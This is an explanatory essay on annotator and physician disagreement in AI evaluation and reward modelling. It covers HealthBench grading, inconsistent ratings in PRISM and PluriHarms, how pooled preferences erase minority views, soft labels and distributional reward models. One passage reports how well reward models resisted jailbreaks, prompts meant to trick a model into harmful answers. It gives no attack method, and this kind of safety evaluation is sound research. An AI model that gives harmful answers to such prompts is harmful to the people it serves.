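Graders also seem to disagree more when information about the user is missing. In a subset of HealthBench, other physicians had noted whether each prompt lacked context or involved genuine medical uncertainty. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where something was missing or unclear, 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Physicians apparently find it fairly easy to agree on how an answer should handle an open medical question, as long as they know enough about the patient. Psychiatrist B said in the interview that each rater has to imagine who will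 receive the answer, and may imagine a different person.

More context wouldn't remove most of the disagreement, since the uncertainty categories explained only about 3% of it. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for another 15.8%. Strictness mattered much more among the psychiatrists, perhaps because a five-point scale leaves more room for a personal standard than a yes-or-no verdict on a written criterion.

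The analysis attributes the remaining 81.8% to the individual case. This share includes real differences between answers on which the physicians agreed, so the analysis goes too far in treating all of it as noise in their judgement. Based on how often the physicians disagreed, roughly three-quarters of it is disagreement. Neither medical specialty nor the text of the answers predicted this disagreement well, so a developer can't easily tell in advance which answers need a third opinion.

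The table uses the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate how many experts would have to judge each item for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.8. Applying the formula to kappa and alpha is an approximation.

| Source | What the experts judged | Agreement for one expert | Experts needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Amount of practical advice | 0.77 | 2 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Correctness, with a reference answer | 0.61 | 3 |
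| *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* | Whether an answer met a criterion | about 0.36 | 7 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Whether a response communicated understanding | 0.29 | 10 |
| Xie and colleagues | Physicians' prescriptions | 0.29 | 10 |
| Jafari and colleagues | All eight factors pooled | 0.27 | 11 |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | Counselling quality, four scales | 0.20 to 0.26 | 12 to 16 |
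| Philipp and colleagues | Difficulty of a question | 0.21 | 16 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Boundaries | 0.09 | 42 |

Model graders also did well on the German task, where physicians agreed fairly closely. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.71 for a typical physician against the consensus of the other nine. In the counselling study, all four model graders overrated overall quality, by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points. They often justified their ratings by citing a respectful tone and an orderly structure, while the experts criticised shallow responses to the client's emotions. Individual counselling experts were unreliable judges of these sessions, but as a group they noticed faults that the models tended to overlook.

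## What a reward model learns from annotators who disagree

None of the three psychiatrists scored the same answer twice, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement came from settled views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-analysed two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and argue that annotators often give ratings without holding the preferences those ratings seem to express. They also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Both figures overstate the effect of removing annotators, but the problem behind them is real. A label trains a reward model in the same way whether the annotator was mistaken, unsure or firmly convinced.

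### The same answer, scored twice

PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave the same answer to the same prompt two scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They sorted the cases into four types:

| Type | What they think happened | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no opinion but had to give a score | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
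| Constructed preference | The person formed an opinion on the spot, based on whatever stood out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misread the answer or the task | A chatbot that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The person had a real view that was still forming | A chatbot agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

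The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that many people answered a survey question almost at random when interviewers repeated it months later.

The researchers chose the types by reading the prompts and answers, not by asking the annotators. They counted generic content as a sign of a non-attitude, so unsurprisingly all 18 cases with generic content are in that group. The same greeting may also have been a better reply at one point in a conversation than at another. The researchers don't report how often people scored identical answers consistently, so we can't calculate a rate of inconsistency from the 44 cases.

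A typical PRISM annotator reportedly gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from about 44,000 pairs matched by prompt. PRISM often has several models' answers to the same prompt, so many of these pairs may be different answers that deserved different scores.

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

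Some of these pairs are closer in meaning than others. In one pair, both versions ask how to reverse-engineer an app and find its weaknesses, but only one adds "without exploiting them". Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as only a difference in wording. But in a pair about self-injury, they treat a similar phrase about avoiding the risks as a good reason for a lower rating. An annotator who took both phrases seriously could count as inconsistent on the first pair.

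### Checking the 18.6% and the 13 points

The headline figures use a different measure. For each annotator, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated how much the person's ratings varied across prompts on one theme, such as privacy, then divided this by the variation among an equal number of the person's ratings picked at random. A ratio near 0 means the person rated everything on the theme almost alike, and a ratio near 1 means their ratings on the theme varied about as much as the random ones.

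This measure can class careful annotators as inconsistent because PluriHarms deliberately varies the severity of its prompts. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from a question about the law to a request for help with stalking. An annotator who rates all five about 80 has a ratio near 0. Another who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may have a ratio near 1, so the measure would class her as the inconsistent one, although she has probably read the prompts more carefully.

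The more consistent half of the annotators had an average rating 13 points higher than the less consistent half. If the developer dropped the less consistent half, the overall average would rise by 6.6 points, about half of that difference.

The 18.6% also seems to combine two results. The researchers simulated majority votes by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 (7.3%) when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Only the sum comes close to 18.6%. Drawing from any random half would probably change some verdicts too, because Li and colleagues chose 64% of the prompts from the middle of the harm scale, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report that comparison.

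Their statistical model gives another reason not to blame particular people. After they accounted for personal traits, differences between themes made up about half of the remaining variation in the ratio, and differences between annotators only about 11%. No trait they examined predicted inconsistency well enough to use for screening.

### Error, ambiguity and differing values

An annotator who answers inconsistently may still have an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a range from no opinion to a settled preference, and they accept that someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. Consistency doesn't prove much either, because two annotators can each be perfectly consistent while answering different questions, for example if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.

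When two annotators disagree, a developer mainly needs to know what would change their minds. If one of them would switch after looking something up or reading more carefully, the disagreement came from error. Guesses by annotators with no opinion also count as error. If they would agree once the prompt or the instructions were clearer, the disagreement came from ambiguity. If they understand the question the same way, accept the same facts and still prefer different answers, they have different values. Disagreement over one pair of answers can have all three causes. The psychiatrists had an ambiguous rubric and also seemed to differ about what a chatbot owes a distressed user.

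### What pooling does to a 60–40 split

Standard training ignores these causes. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a score difference of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the best policy under the penalised objective gives them with odds of

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, that is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives A about 98% of the time.

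| Split among annotators | Score difference | Share of A at β = 1 | Share of A at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 0.040 | 51% | 60% |
| 55–45 | 0.201 | 55% | 88% |
| 60–40 | 0.405 | 60% | 98% |
| 70–30 | 0.847 | 70% | 99.98% |

The reward model learned the 60–40 split exactly, so the minority's answer disappears only when the policy maximises the reward. DPO has the same effect because it aims at the same best policy. As with sycophancy, the starting model also matters. If it gave B 90% of the time, the best policy at β = 0.1 would still give B 13.5% of the time.

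Whether 98% is a good result depends on why the annotators disagree. If 20% of them know that A is correct and the other 80% guess, A also gets 60% of the votes, and the policy should nearly always give A. If 40% of people have a considered preference for B, the policy will nearly always give them the answer they like less.

Asking people twice can separate these cases. The table assumes that they don't remember their first choice.

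| What lies behind the 60–40 split | How often a person makes the same choice twice |
|---|---|
| 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B | 100% |
| 20% know that A is right and the rest guess | 60% |
| Everyone slightly prefers A and picks it 60% of the time | 52% |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. This minimum is harder to meet with a large pool of occasional annotators. NVIDIA's annotators for HelpSteer3 averaged 20 to 30 judgements each, so 15 repeats would have increased their work by at least half.

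### How much each side cares

A vote for A also doesn't show how much the choice matters to the voter. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, but the poorer users badly need to know about it.

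Suppose, with invented numbers, that information about a grant is worth +10 to the 20% of users who are poor and −1 to the other 80%. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so including it does more good than harm. But answers that omit it win 80% of the comparisons. At β = 0.1, a policy initially equally likely to include or omit the grant would end up mentioning it about once in a million answers (odds of 1 to 4¹⁰).

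Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two possible answers, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks them by their Borda count. In the setting they analyse, this is the probability that an answer beats a randomly chosen alternative. The Borda count is an old voting rule, and it can choose an answer that most people reject in a direct comparison.

Suppose a client asks about a doubtful tax deduction. Answer A advises against claiming it, B advises claiming it and disclosing the doubt, and C advises claiming it without disclosing the doubt. Sixty percent of the tax lawyers who judge the answers rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

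| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of the lawyers prefer A to B. If the model never wrote answers like C, A would get the highest reward. The reward can therefore depend on which bad answers the model happened to produce when the developer collected the comparisons.

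The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the lawyers who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Paid specialists may have little reason to misreport their preferences, but users who want a public chatbot to take their side have more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that pooling works when the variation in people's judgements is independent across answers and has the same distribution for every answer. Under mild further conditions, the reward model then ranks answers by their average value to people. Ordinary random error can meet these requirements, but unequal stakes like those in the grant example don't. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

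Numerical ratings could supply the missing information, but only if one person's 10 means the same as another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving strong preferences more weight also risks letting a small group with extreme views decide the outcome.

### Dropping disputed items

A developer can collect several votes on each pair and discard the pairs on which people disagree, as NVIDIA did with widely spread scores. Suppose it has many similar prompts, each with a 60–40 split in the population, and asks five people about each one. What the reward model learns depends on how the developer uses their votes:

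| Use of the five votes | Prompts kept | Share of labels for A | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on every vote | 100% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Train on the majority's choice | 100% | 68% | 0.77 |
| Keep only prompts where four or five agree | 42% | 79% | 1.35 |

If A is the correct answer and the votes for B are mistakes, dropping disputed prompts raises label accuracy from 60% to 79%, but the developer pays for five votes per prompt and loses more than half of the prompts. If the split reflects different values, the same filter makes opinion look much more one-sided than it is. Controversial prompts still get into the training data, because some groups of five mostly agree by chance, usually on the majority's answer.

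If the disagreement comes from ambiguity, the filter may discard the prompts that could have taught the model to ask what the user meant.

Dropping inconsistent annotators has the same purpose as dropping disputed items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest dropping responses that fail every check, but say it is still unknown whether filtering improves a reward model.

### Soft labels

With a soft label, the developer trains on the share of annotators who chose each answer, instead of on a single winner. If p is the share who chose A and d is the difference between the scores of A and B, the loss is

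L = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(d))

The soft-label loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, so a 60–40 split again gives a reward difference of 0.405. Training on soft labels is the same as training on every vote separately, except for how much weight each prompt gets. Soft labels therefore correct the error introduced by majority voting, but a policy trained at β = 0.1 will still give A 98% of the time.

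A developer would have to raise β to 1 to make the policy give both answers in proportion to annotators' choices. That would also preserve their mistakes. If 10% of annotators chose a dangerous answer by accident, a policy that initially gave both answers equal probability would learn to give the dangerous one 10% of the time.

Li and colleagues report a related result about predictions, not training. WildGuard, a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, missed individual annotators' ratings by an average of 40.3 points when it answered yes or no, and by 36.4 points when the researchers used its probabilities. Random ratings missed by 38.6 points, so the yes-or-no answers did worse than chance. Soft labels also cost more to collect, since at five votes per pair the same budget covers only a fifth as many pairs.

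### Reward models that predict a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, every answer has a mean score μ and a standard deviation s, which is large when people are likely to disagree about the answer. The predicted probability that A beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version divides the scale into evenly spaced scores and predicts a probability for each.

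A 60–40 split on one pair of answers can't show whether annotators disagree strongly or find the two about equally good. The reward model has to learn this from how similar answers do in other comparisons. A mediocre answer usually loses to good answers and beats bad ones, while a divisive answer wins a fair share against both.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, in which annotators had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They didn't tell the model which instruction applied to which pair. They then measured how much of the variation in scores the text of the answers could explain. The text explained 89% for a model trained only on the helpfulness data, 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness data, and 53% for one trained on both, so the method detected that the combined data mixed two standards.

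They also made the reward more cautious by scoring each answer at the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution. If one answer has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0, their cautious scores are about 0.5 and −0.8. The less divisive answer scores higher despite its lower mean. The table shows how this worked on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

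| Reward model, trained on both kinds of data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, with cautious scores | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, with cautious scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution made the reward models slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks until the researchers also changed how they used the distribution. The best version failed about half as often as the ordinary reward model but lost 2 points of accuracy on helpfulness. The researchers tested only the reward models. They expect a policy trained on them to be safer, but did not show this. Anthropic knew which instruction each annotator had followed, so it could have trained two reward models instead. The method is more useful when no one recorded why the annotators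 disagreed.

Cautious scoring is also a decision about whose objections count. If 2% of annotators strongly objected to a medically correct answer, the bottom 1% of its scores would reflect their view, and the reward could favour a vaguer answer.

### Models of individual annotators

A developer can predict what each person would say instead of how much people will disagree. Li and colleagues gave language models one annotator's ratings of 100 prompts and asked for that person's ratings of 50 others. For comparison, they also gave the models the average ratings of all annotators.

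| What GPT-4.1 had to work from | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 26.3 |
| Average ratings of 100 prompts | 25.4 |
| A written summary of the person's values | 23.3 |
| The person's own ratings of 100 prompts | 19.6 |

The average ratings hardly helped, but the person's own ratings reduced the error by about a quarter. GPT-5, with an error of 19.5, did no better than GPT-4.1. The written summaries, a method Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2025, lost much of the useful information.

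This is evidence that the annotators' ratings were not mostly random, because random answers can't be predicted from a person's earlier ones. But part of the gain may come from learning whether an annotator tends to give high or low numbers. That habit would cancel out in comparisons, so the gain there could be smaller.

Grouping people by background seems to work less well. Annotators with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, and more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. But demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. Most of the variation came from the prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain. Even so, a model of what educated people think would describe most educated individuals poorly.

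A model of an individual annotator needs a lot of data from that person. A physician who spent five minutes on each of 100 answers would work for more than eight hours before the developer could predict their ratings of new ones. The developer can then use the predictions to adapt answers to each user, which is reasonable for tone but would be a mistake for the dose of a drug. Or it can choose which annotators' predicted votes determine the result, and in what proportions, as in "jury learning", a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues.

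### Clearer instructions

Statistical methods can't recover which meaning of "helpful" an annotator had in mind if nobody recorded it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing broad terms with separate questions, such as whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written, and telling annotators how to weigh them. They also recommend an "unsure" option. Coyne cites research from 2024 in which separate judgements like these worked better than overall ones.

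A developer can find unclear items by writing two equivalent versions of 10% to 15% of its prompts and checking whether the ratings differ. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that this and repeated items together cost 15% to 25% of the annotation budget, although their worked example comes to only 7% to 10%. Interviews with 10 to 20 annotators can reveal how they read the instructions, which consistency checks cannot do. Ghafouri and colleagues include interviews in a more thorough programme that adds at least 50% to the budget.

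Clearer instructions can also hide a disagreement about values, such as the one among the psychiatrists over AI disclaimers. Whether the developer is entitled to settle such a disagreement with an instruction depends on why it asked psychiatrists.

### Why the developer asked

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the first, extension, they stand in for the developer and apply its judgement to cases it has no time to consider. In the second, evidence, they help the developer find something out, either a fact or what a community thinks. In the third, authority, they decide on behalf of the public, and their choice counts because of whom they represent, even if no answer is objectively right. Each role gives a 60–40 split a different meaning:

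| Role | Whom to choose | What the split means | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Some have misread the developer's wishes | Ask the developer and clarify the instructions |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Some are mistaken | Check the fact, and give more weight to those who know |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | The community is divided | Keep the split, with soft labels or a distribution |
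| Authority | A random, representative group | The group has to settle a dispute | Use a fair procedure, such as a majority vote with safeguards for minorities |

Dropping outliers makes sense when annotators stand in for the developer, but when they represent the public, it amounts to removing voters for voting the wrong way. Coyne therefore thinks agreement is a poor measure of quality in that role, and also when a developer wants to know how opinion divides. He considers extension and authority incompatible, because a group chosen for agreeing with the developer can't also be an independent check on it.

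Developers usually hire specialists for evidence about facts. A company may ask physicians to apply its own guidelines, but if it only wants the model to be right about medicine, Coyne's argument implies that it should choose physicians for their knowledge rather than for agreeing with its staff.

Medical knowledge gives physicians special standing on only some parts of a medical answer. If a user asks about ending treatment for a dying relative, physicians can supply evidence about the likely course of the illness. Coyne regards the tone of the answer as largely the developer's choice. Informed people persistently disagree about whether the chatbot should recommend a course of action, and a panel of physicians doesn't represent the public. Coyne recommends splitting such judgements into parts, each with its own annotators, instructions and method of combining votes.

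The division is hard to make because people also disagree about which questions are factual. Coyne would have a representative group decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election, although he accepts that there is an objective answer. The group could vote for the chatbot to withhold the true answer, which a developer that treated the question as factual would not allow.

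Annotators may also have limited authority, because the developer writes their instructions, pays them and can ignore the result. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then do not interfere with them, and that a company could do the same. He warns against claiming such independence without granting it. A company that says it relied on outside judgement, but overrules that judgement when it disagrees, appears to have handed over responsibility that it still holds.

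Separate rewards for accuracy, tone and contested choices must be combined to train one policy. Coyne leaves open how to weigh them, and suggests that the same three roles apply to that decision. If the developer sets the weights, it decides how to resolve conflicts between the rewards, even if independent specialists supplied every label.
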